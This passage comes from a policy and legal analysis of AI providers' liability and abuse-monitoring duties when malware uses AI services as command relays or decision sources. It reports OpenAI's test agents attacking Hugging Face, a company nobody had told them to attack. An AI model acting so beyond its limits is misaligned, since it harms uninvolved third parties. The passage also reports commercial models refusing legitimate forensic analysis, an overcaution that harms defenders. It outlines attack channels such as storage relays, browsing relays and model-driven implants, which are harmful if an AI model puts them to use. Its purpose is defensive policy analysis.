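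If Bonta wins on public nuisance, prosecutors might try the same theory against a provider that repeatedly ignores reports of malware. The theory is useful to them because it concerns a danger to the public and does not require them to trace one victim's loss to one model's answer. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida also pleads public nuisance, along with negligence and strict liability, in a suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, though that suit is not about an intrusion.

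### The EU's hosting safe harbour

In the EU, national law determines whether a provider owes a victim compensation, and the Digital Services Act limits that liability for intermediary services. Article 6 protects a hosting company that does not know about illegal content. To stay protected after learning of the content, the company must remove it or disable access "expeditiously". If the victim claims damages, the company can also lose its protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

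OpenAI would have a good case for this protection over SesameOp, because it stored messages at the customer's request and disabled the key after Microsoft reported it. Article 8 forbids a general obligation to monitor what customers store, so a court couldn't fault OpenAI simply for not scanning all its customers' messages. Under Article 7, a company does not lose the safe harbour merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

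Article 16 requires hosting companies to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A report gives the company legal knowledge only if a diligent reviewer could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A link to some encrypted text probably would not be enough, but a malware sample containing the account's key, with an explanation of what the malware does, might well be. Yao and colleagues could not attach their evidence to the reporting form, which could have delayed when the company legally knew of the abuse.

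The safe harbour fits the other two uses badly. A model's answer is not something the attacker stored with the provider, so Article 6 does not naturally apply to a decision source. For a browsing relay, the provider might claim the separate protection in Article 4 for companies that only transmit information. But that protection excludes a company that selects or modifies what it transmits, and an assistant that summarises a page does both. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided either point. If a provider falls outside the safe harbour, the victim still has to prove a claim under national law.

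Under Article 18, hosting companies must also promptly inform law enforcement when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An attack that shuts down a hospital's systems could meet this test, but ordinary password theft or long-term espionage like the SesameOp intrusion probably would not. The article applies only to hosting companies and does not require them to tell the victim.

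American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it has no general counterpart for hacking.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Older products remain under the previous rules, though a substantial change can bring a product under the new rules.

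Most victims of the intrusions described so far could not claim under it. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The rules do not cover property used only for professional purposes, or any data used for professional purposes. A company could not recover what it paid investigators to remove SesameOp, but a person could at least bring a claim if an implant erased their family photographs.

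The victim would have to show that the AI system was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. This is easy to argue for a product with a security flaw that lets criminals attack its own user. When an implant uses an AI system as a decision source, however, the system works normally, and the person harmed may never have heard of it. The victim would have to argue that a safe model would have refused, or that a safe service would have cut off the implant. No court has decided whether failing to do so is a defect.

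Two of the directive's rules would make the claim easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

The company liable may not be the one that trained the model. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the result. With LAMEHUG, a court would have to consider whether Alibaba released Qwen as part of its business and what Hugging Face supplied.

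The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A business that falls outside the product rules therefore has to rely on ordinary national negligence law.

### Duties to report incidents

The EU's AI Act and two American state laws require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. These rules help governments learn about dangers, but they do not in themselves compensate victims. Each report covers a single incident, unlike the periodic transparency reports.

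| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
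| Who can enforce it | The European Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status that the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Their providers must track and report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the voluntary code of practice, they have two days to report such disruption, five days for a serious security breach involving the model, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

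An attacker who used a covered model to shut down a power network would probably trigger the duty. SesameOp probably would not have triggered it, because the attackers never ran a model. A large theft of personal data is a less clear case, because the definition also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights.

California's and New York's laws set a much higher bar for harm. Both cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and place additional duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the harm must arise from a "single incident".

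California's definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A working copy of CLOSEDQUORUM might fit that description, but the developer would have to report a campaign on this ground only if it caused enormous damage. The laws also require a report in some cases where a model deceives its own developer, but an attacker's use of a model would not normally involve that.

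Neither state gives the victim of an intrusion a right to sue under these laws. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which contained liability provisions for AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the later bills' emphasis on transparency as partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A victim might still use a published framework as evidence, arguing that the provider failed to take precautions it had itself described as necessary.

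### Federal bills

The Trump administration has favoured lawsuits over new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts think American law may not cover AI agents that act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who should pay.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle the question, and none of them is law:

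- The AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).
- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking in both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
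- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.

The AI LEAD Act might help the victim of an attack that used a browsing relay. The text reproduced on Congress.wiki requires a person who alleges a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The victim could cite Check Point's recommendations, such as requiring a login, as that alternative. The provider would probably answer that anonymous access has legitimate uses.

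The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and freedom for states to adopt stronger protections. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a liability clause that goes further, "holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third-parties".

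That description clearly fits the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. It is less clear whether it fits CLOSEDQUORUM, because the model's developer did not intend the theft, but the person running the implant did, and the model did roughly what that person wanted. A storage relay would almost certainly fall outside the clause, because the model takes no action. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are seeking comments, so the final wording could settle the CLOSEDQUORUM question either way.

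## What duties AI providers should bear

Present law gives the victim of an intrusion little chance of a successful claim against an AI provider. Whether providers ought to do more is a separate question, and the usual argument that they should has three premises:

1. The provider can see or stop some harm that the victim cannot.
2. It can do so at a tolerable cost.
3. It profits from the service that the attacker is using.

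The argument's conclusion is that the provider should act. The first two premises resemble the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 argument for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The third helps explain why the provider should pay for the work, instead of the victim or the taxpayer. It isn't strictly necessary, though, because a non-profit host that knew an attacker was using one of its keys would still have good reason to disable that key.

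### How the premises fare in each kind of abuse

A provider can stop the harm from a storage relay such as SesameOp but can hardly detect it. Once Microsoft had found the key, only OpenAI could disable it or search the account for other victims. Disabling a key takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in checking the report. OpenAI profited very little from the account because the attackers barely used it.

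The provider of a browsing relay sees far more than the victim does because the whole exchange passes through its systems. But it could close an attacker's account only if it required visitors to log in, which would mostly burden millions of harmless visitors. These visitors pay nothing, so the provider benefits from them indirectly.

When malware relies on a model to make decisions, the provider can read the prompts and refuse to answer them, which no victim can do. Refusing may prevent very little, because malware such as CLOSEDQUORUM can switch to another model. The argument that providers bear duties because they profit from misuse is strongest when the attacker uses a stolen API key. If NIK C2 sends its prompts with the victim's own key, the victim pays the provider to analyse the data stolen from them.

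The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face suggests that a provider may not notice harm before outsiders do. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried out the attack from 9 to 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were looking at the same incident.

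OpenAI was running those models in its own test, with no customer's privacy to protect. If OpenAI took a week to make the connection under those conditions, it would be unreasonable to punish providers for every implant they fail to notice. The argument from the three premises supports a duty to act on known misuse much more strongly than a duty to detect it.

It also depends on the unstated premise that acting reduces the harm and doesn't just move it to another service. This is doubtful for new victims, because attackers can open new accounts. It is more plausible for already infected machines, because few of the implants that Fuller and colleagues studied had a backup channel.

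### Acting on reports

The best-supported duty is to act on a credible report within a set time. A report could count as credible if it contained a malware sample, the key or stored item that the sample uses, and an explanation of how the two connect. GitHub and Google each took more than three months on average to respond to Yao and colleagues, so a limit of a week or two would have shortened the wait considerably at both companies.

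The EU's general rule on illegal content sets no fixed deadline, but lawmakers have set deadlines for some material. The EU gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, and the US Take It Down Act gives them 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. Reviewers can usually recognize such material by looking at it. The same deadlines would be too short for a report about encrypted messages, because the reviewer has to understand a piece of malware first.

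The strongest objection to a deadline is that it encourages providers to disable first and check later. A company could also send a false report to take a competitor offline. A sensible rule would therefore set a deadline for deciding, not for removal, and would begin that period only when the provider has the sample.

Whether a provider should employ people to do this depends on how many incidents it has. Suppose that an abuse desk costs $2 million a year and shortens each incident by 100 days, and that an open channel does $1,000 of harm a day. The desk then prevents $100,000 of harm per incident:

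| Incidents a year | Cost of the desk | Harm prevented | Harm prevented if half the attackers reconnect at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 20 | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 40 | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |

The desk breaks even at 20 incidents, so it is clearly worthwhile at 40 and a waste of money at 10. If half the attackers carry on through another channel, it breaks even at 40. American judges apply similar reasoning in negligence cases. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

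These figures are only illustrative. Saving 100 days is realistic for a company that responds as slowly as GitHub did, but not for one that responds as quickly as Pastebin did.

At 40 incidents, the $4 million gain goes entirely to the victims, while the provider bears a $2 million expense. Good advice alone may not persuade a provider that considers only its own accounts.

Confirmed command-and-control (C2) cases at AI companies are probably too rare to justify a dedicated team. But one team can handle every kind of cyber misuse, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. If one in forty of those accounts did harm on the scale assumed here, Anthropic would reach the break-even point.

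The test suggests that duties should vary with a host's size or, better, with its number of incidents. A host with two incidents a year shouldn't have to fund a $2 million abuse desk. It needs a mailbox that someone reads and an employee who is allowed to disable a key, and several small hosts could share a specialist to check the samples. Exempting small hosts would be a mistake, because attackers would soon learn which hosts were exempt. Small hosts can reasonably object to the burden of staffing and audit rules, but they should still have to disable a key after receiving proof that it is being misused.

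### Logs, logins and warnings

A provider that responds promptly still needs records to find out what the account did. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI models while people are using them, cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that record-keeping be one of the roles of computing providers. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's Vertex AI service keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain models. The SesameOp attackers had been inside their victim's network for several months when Microsoft investigated, so a 30-day log could easily have missed the beginning of the intrusion.

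A limited duty would require providers to keep a record of the API key, time, size and network address of each request, but not the prompt or the answer. These records would often be enough to find other machines that used the same key. The cost should be modest, since all four providers in Ansari's review already measure each request for billing. The main objection is privacy. Even without prompts, a list of addresses and times can reveal where someone was and when they were working, and a thief or a government may obtain it. A short, fixed retention period reduces that risk but does not remove it.

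Check Point is the main proponent of restricting anonymous web access. Requiring a login would probably only slow attackers down, because they can register again. It would most hurt people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as those researching an illness or living under a repressive government.

Providers could largely avoid this drawback with a narrower restriction. They could let anonymous visitors chat and search but require a login before the assistant opens an address that the visitor supplies, especially an obscure one. Check Point Research relied on opening user-supplied addresses in its test, and most users never need that function.

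Warning victims should be less controversial. Anthropic already warns victims in some cases and, according to a SecurityWeek report cited by Cisco Talos, has also warned Claude users whose computers were infected with password-stealing malware. A quick warning may save the owner of a stolen key from a large bill. Other victims are harder to find, because a computer name in an account may not identify an organisation.

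A duty to warn also faces a legal obstacle. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), the sponsors of a US cloud security bill say that companies face "extraordinary legal risks" if they disclose customers' records to the government. The sponsors have a bill to promote, but their concern is reasonable. A duty to warn needs to come with explicit permission to share the minimum a victim needs, such as the infected machine's name and the dates of contact. It should also allow a short delay when an immediate warning could alert the attacker.

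### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Governments want incident reports because an agency that receives several can notice a campaign that no single company would recognise. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has relied on critical infrastructure operators to report attacks voluntarily. After the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, officials and lawmakers worried that this left the government unaware of major incidents, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

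Congress passed a law in 2022 to make such reports mandatory. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and in July 2026 it still hoped to finish by September. A similar duty for AI providers could take just as long to put into practice.

What a company has to report also matters. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 25 June, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities to the government. This requirement would not necessarily cover an ordinary model that an implant had queried for three weeks, or a storage relay that ran no model.

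The usual objection is that reporting takes staff away from handling the incident. Deadlines are also hard to set while a company is still working out what happened. According to SANS, a security training organisation, a post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach that the affected team reviewed leaves disclosure deadlines and liability as open questions. A short first notice with a fuller report later would reduce the burden. Providers should report only confirmed abuse, since an agency that receives every automated alert will learn very little.

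### Identity checks and the American cloud proposal

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares AI developers with banks, which must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. It proposes similar know-your-customer checks for people who want access to model capabilities that could help both attackers and defenders. Developers would also need to check over time whether a customer's requests matched the customer's stated purpose.

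The American government has already proposed identity checks for cloud services. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules on 19 January 2021, and the department published its proposal three years later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), companies that rent out servers would have to:

- verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of it;
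- make sure that their foreign resellers did the same;
- report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist in hacking.

The department could also restrict accounts from a country or person with a record of abuse. Its reasons are that attackers rent a server for a short time and quickly replace it, and that resellers may not know who their customers are. These reasons apply equally well to AI services.

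Commenters on an earlier outline generally supported checking customers, though some argued that skilled attackers would get around the checks. Commenters also told the department that cloud companies did not collect a standard set of information from new customers, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Most expected the new requirements to be expensive.

The full proposal drew sharper criticism. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that it extended well beyond rented servers to services such as content delivery networks and domain name lookup, and that it included audits, advance government approval and criminal penalties. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition had no coherent scope and that the text did not make clear what companies had to do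 to comply. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, shared the government's aim but expected the measures to be ineffective, according to its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024).

Almost three years after publication, the rule still appears to be a proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the text. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still treated the final rule as pending in 2026. In May 2026, Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel. President Trump has revoked the 2023 order behind the proposal's sections on resellers and AI training, which weakens their legal basis.

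Congress has turned to the related problem of Chinese companies renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of such chips. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Senate version covers rented servers but not managed services that run on them. An implant that queries a model would probably fall outside the Senate version too, because it would be using a managed service.

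Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill's purpose is to stop Chinese companies from training AI models, and malware is at most a side issue. Moolenaar says it will "require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, while *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes the reporting of suspected misuse as voluntary. Both statements can be true.

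Identity checks would give uneven protection against C2. Ansari rates 20 measures against 12 combinations of an opponent's skill and role, such as a skilled user or a dishonest company that runs the model. Account identity and request tracing are relevant to six of these combinations, and Ansari judges them adequate in two, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two. Ansari rates none of the 20 measures as adequate against a company with a state's resources.

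Identity checks also don't stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a verified customer. Tan adds that shell companies can hide a customer's real owner and that VPNs disguise the customer's location.

Providers could limit the burden of checking customers by checking only heavy users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers add up each customer's computing time and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without reading any data. This could work against an attacker who runs a month-long campaign with a model. However, an implant that sends a model one short query a day would never come near the threshold, and a customer refused by one company can spread the work across several.

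Identity records are also a target for thieves. In *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, Geudens argues that mandatory checks create the stores of data that thieves want. The article's main example is the November 2026 theft of personal data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders from a company serving municipal recycling centres. That data did not come from identity checks, but a leak of passport scans from an AI company could do more damage.

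Full customer checks are easiest to justify for resellers, customers who buy access in bulk, and anyone who wants a model the provider withholds from the public. Checking one reseller, and requiring it to know its own customers, does far more to prevent misuse than collecting a passport from every student who opens an account.

### Four ways to enforce the duties

| Rule | When the provider pays the victim | What it encourages | Main weakness |
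|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever its service contributed to the harm | Every precaution worth its cost, and perhaps offering less of the service | Charges providers for attacks they could not have noticed |
| Negligence | When it failed to take reasonable care | Precautions that a court is likely to expect | Slow and uncertain until courts have decided several cases |
| Conditional safe harbour | When it is otherwise liable and did not meet the listed conditions | Meeting the conditions | The list may become outdated or turn into a formality |
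| Voluntary rules | Only if existing law already requires it | Whatever protects its reputation and customers | Does little about the slowest companies |

An advantage of strict liability is that an AI company would have to count the harm its precautions don't prevent when deciding whether to offer, say, anonymous browsing at all. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence makes a business careful but gives it no reason to limit a risky activity, because a careful business pays nothing for the harm it still causes.

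Strict liability would have made OpenAI pay for SesameOp even if nobody there could have recognised its encrypted messages. It might lead companies to read far more of their customers' conversations, or to refuse small customers. It also does not settle how to divide the damages among four providers that each gave CLOSEDQUORUM one vote. The case for strict liability is much stronger when a company's own agents attack someone, as OpenAI's did, because the company chose the test and controlled the models.

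Negligence fits the cost test better because liability depends on whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented more harm than it cost. But providers would not know for years what courts considered reasonable. Victims would also struggle to prove negligence, because the provider holds most of the evidence.

A safe harbour can make the standard clear in advance. The cloud proposal offers a modest precedent. A company could skip the identity checks if the government found that it followed good security practice against abuse. Clifford Chance (2024) reports that the department asked the public which "safe harbor" activities should qualify. Some commenters opposed any exemption, arguing that it defeated the purpose of the rule.

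A safe harbour motivates companies only if they face some liability outside it. After the *Cox* decision on copyright, an American internet provider has much less reason to meet the conditions of the copyright safe harbour, because it is unlikely to be liable anyway. Lawmakers who want AI providers to run a good abuse desk would therefore have to create a duty first. The most defensible duty is a narrow one that makes a provider liable for the harm that follows if it ignores a credible report. A provider that decided on the report in time, kept the limited logs and warned the people it could identify would be protected.

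Voluntary rules cost least and can change quickly, which matters while attackers' methods are still developing. They have also produced some of the best work so far, such as Anthropic's warnings to victims. But the companies that adopt them will probably be those that already take abuse seriously. Resellers favored by criminals and neglectful hosts have little reason to join.

Any of the mandatory rules could lead to more wrongful suspensions, because a provider pays when it misses an attack but seldom when it interrupts a legitimate business. In the earlier example, the desk with 40 incidents produced a net gain of $2 million. Suspending 40 innocent companies, at a cost of $50,000 each, would erase that gain. The safe harbour should therefore protect only providers that take the narrowest effective action, tell the customer why and offer a fast appeal. For a stolen key, the narrowest action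 may be to block the requests that match the malware and give the owner a few hours to replace the key.

### Whether attackers would switch to open-weight models

Attackers can avoid commercial AI services by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No provider can then revoke their access or search logs of their activity. Commenters raised the same concern about the cloud proposal, warning that customers would move to foreign companies, and Tan expects that stricter checks could push some data centres towards Chinese suppliers.

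Rules that rely on a model's refusals face a serious objection. Ansari points out that someone who retrains an open model can remove its built-in safeguards, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive. An attacker who uses a provider's model to make decisions could therefore switch fairly easily to an open model on a rented server.

Attackers who switched to an open-weight model on their own servers would have to pay for the computing power, and their implant would contact a server that defenders can block without cutting anyone off from ChatGPT or Gemini. An open-weight model could not replace either of the two kinds of relay. SesameOp, for example, needed OpenAI's storage and trusted address, not a model. Pushing attackers back to their own servers would remove the advantage that led them to use an AI service, though it would not end the attacks.

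### When safeguards block defenders

Provider safeguards can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when it tried to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents that had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the material to leading commercial models. The log contained real attack commands, malicious code and traces of command and control (C2), and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

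The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. ToxNetV2, the botnet controller described earlier, uses the same model for advice, so refusals by commercial services had not kept attackers from getting that kind of help.

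Cisco Talos calls this effect a "safety penalty" and says the refusal delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face must have lost some time on the blocked requests, but in its account it mentions no delay and emphasises how quickly the analysis went. It also says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A smaller company without the hardware or staff to run a large model might have fared much worse.

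*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders. That may help in a future attack, but it would not have changed the refusals by Anthropic's models. Approval after a breach also comes too late. The attackers spread through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, and a victim can hardly wait for a provider to process an application while that happens. Providers that want their safeguards to block attackers should approve incident responders in advance and staff an emergency route for everyone else. This is a better use of identity checks than demanding documents from the general public, because the person being checked benefits.

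A law that punished providers for every harmful answer would give them a reason to refuse more forensic work. A law could instead require them to disable a reported key, keep a record of its use and warn its owner, none of which requires the model to refuse anything. Defenders would still be wise to prepare for refusals, and Hugging Face advises them to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident.

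## How monitoring by outcome could work

When a provider disables a reported key or warns its owner, it acts on evidence that an attack has happened, and it could base its monitoring on the same kind of evidence. With outcome-based monitoring, the provider identifies misuse by its effects, such as infected machines, reports from victims and malware samples that match an account. Content-based monitoring relies on the wording of prompts and answers, while monitoring of account behaviour relies on the timing, number and origin of requests and on who pays for them.

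A request to a model for commands that list the documents on a computer might come from an administrator or from an implant like LAMEHUG, and the wording does not show which. If the request arrives from forty unrelated networks under one API key, that is unusual, but a company that sells a maintenance tool to forty customers would produce the same pattern. If an investigator then finds that key in a malicious program on a ministry's computer, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

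Outcome-based monitoring is a proposal, but companies already do several parts of it. OpenAI traced SesameOp's key to an account after Microsoft shared its findings. Google searched for calendars that resembled the ones APT41 had used. GitHub scans public code for keys and alerts the companies that issued them. Companies have published much less about how they weigh conflicting evidence, or how they check afterwards that an attacker has lost access to the channel.

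### From outside evidence to a decision

The provider first needs a way to collect evidence from outside. A malware sample that contains a key is the most useful evidence, because the key identifies an account. Victims and intrusion investigators can add the times and network addresses of the infected machines' requests.

Attackers' own files can also help. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes more than 350 files from an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Most were malicious scripts written by AI, and they showed that the attacker had used two commercial AI tools. The tools' providers could have compared the scripts with their own records, if they still had those records.

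An alert about a leaked key is weaker evidence because it shows only that a stranger could use the account. It is still worth acting on because stolen keys are bought and sold.

Defenders can also plant keys for thieves to find. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a set of decoy servers holding fake Amazon credentials. Over six days, six rented machines stole 53 of them and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried the stolen credential on the cheapest model in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. No honest customer has reason to use a planted key, so watching for these attempts produces almost no false alarms. Each attempt also gives the provider the thief's network address, which the provider can look for among requests made with real customers' keys.

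The next step is to link the evidence to accounts. A key identifies one account, and the provider can then look for others with the same payment method, source addresses or naming pattern. It has to do this carefully, because thousands of unrelated users may share one office or VPN address.

The provider then has to weigh the evidence. A key in a sample shows only that the malware's author had the key. The account holder may not be the attacker, and the malware may never have used the account, since anyone could put a competitor's leaked key into a program and upload it to VirusTotal. The provider can check the claim against its records. If the program contacts the service every few minutes, the account should show requests at that rate, and some should come from the network where the investigator found the program.

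The addresses will not always match. Microsoft found that SesameOp's settings could include the address of a proxy, a server that relays requests. If the attackers used that option, OpenAI would have seen the proxy's address. A mismatch should therefore lower the provider's confidence but not end the inquiry.

Detecting an implant's requests doesn't establish whether the account's owner is an attacker or a victim, but the account's history can help. The owner is probably a victim if the account had two years of ordinary use before it suddenly began to send those requests, and probably an attacker if the account is new and has done nothing else.

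The response should depend on the strength of the evidence and on who seems to own the account:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One weak signal | Keep the account's request records for longer; change nothing for the customer |
| Two independent signals | Have an analyst look, limit the rate of requests, or ask the customer to log in again |
| Proof of abuse, and the owner appears to be the attacker | Disable the key and the account, preserve the records, search for related accounts and warn victims |
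| Proof of abuse, and the owner appears to be a victim | Block the requests that match the malware, tell the owner and help replace the key |

When their key stops working, the attackers also learn that someone has found them. If investigators are still tracing them through a network, the provider and the victim might agree to wait a few hours before disabling the key, although the channel stays open during that time.

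Finally, the provider checks whether the takedown worked. An implant with a fixed key will probably keep sending that key after the provider has disabled it. Each rejected request then points to a machine that is still infected, so the provider can count these machines and warn their owners. If the rejected requests stop and the victim reports no further activity from the implant, the takedown probably worked. If the requests stop but the victim still sees stolen data leaving, the attacker has found another channel.

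### Signals for each use

| Use | Signs in the provider's own records | Outside evidence that would support them | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage relay | Items created and deleted without any use of a model; items named after computers; regular checks for new messages | The key in a malware sample; a victim's firewall records of the same requests | A developer testing a product, or a program that synchronises files |
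| Browsing relay | Repeated visits to one obscure page; page addresses that differ only in a string of data | The page's address in a malware sample; a victim's report of a hidden browser window | Automated testing of a website |
| Decision source | Short, almost identical prompts about different computers; answers from the same few options; one key in use on unrelated networks | The key or the prompt's fixed wording in a malware sample; the owner's report of a stolen key | A support tool that diagnoses customers' machines |

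Only the signs of storage relays come from a real intrusion, SesameOp. The others are mostly inferred from Check Point's test and CLOSEDQUORUM's code, and real attackers may behave differently.

A provider can detect most of these signs without reading any prompts. For example, it can see from the timing, size and origin of requests that a program is checking in every minute from a dozen companies. It needs the content only to compare the wording of prompts and answers.

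With an anonymous browsing relay, the provider has to link the evidence to the attacker's web page instead of an account.

### Why one signal is not enough

Attackers are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector is unreliable. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them serve malware. A detector that catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 950 accounts that serve malware and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 9% of the flags would be correct, and suspending every flagged account would cut off about ten innocent customers for each attacker.

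A second signal changes this if it comes from a separate source. Suppose that it appears in 40% of the accounts that serve malware and 0.2% of innocent accounts, which makes it 200 times likelier in the first group. If the provider acts only where both signals are present, it is left with 380 accounts that serve malware and about 20 innocent ones:

| Accounts | Serve malware | Innocent | Share that serve malware |
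|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | about 10,000 | 8.7% |
| Flagged, and showing an independent second signal | 380 | about 20 | 95% |
| Flagged, and showing a second signal that overlaps with the first | 380 | about 1,000 | 28% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a given account serves malware are 1 to 9,999. The detector is 950 times more likely to flag an account that serves malware than one that doesn't (95% divided by 0.1%), so a flag raises the odds to about 0.095 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 200 gives 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

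The multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent within each group. Among innocent accounts, for instance, the second signal must be no more common in those the detector flags than in the rest. This condition would fail if the detector reacted to accounts that create and delete many files and the second signal was a regular check for new messages, because a harmless synchronisation program does both. The second signal might then appear in 10% of the innocent accounts that the detector has already flagged, not 0.2%. About 1,000 innocent customers would remain flagged, and a provider that still believed the 95% figure would suspend them, although only 28% of the flags would be right.

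Outside evidence, such as a malware sample found on a victim's computer, helps because it usually doesn't depend on the quirks of the provider's detector. But outside sources can overlap. If three security companies list the same address because they copied it from one report, the provider should count the three listings as one piece of evidence.

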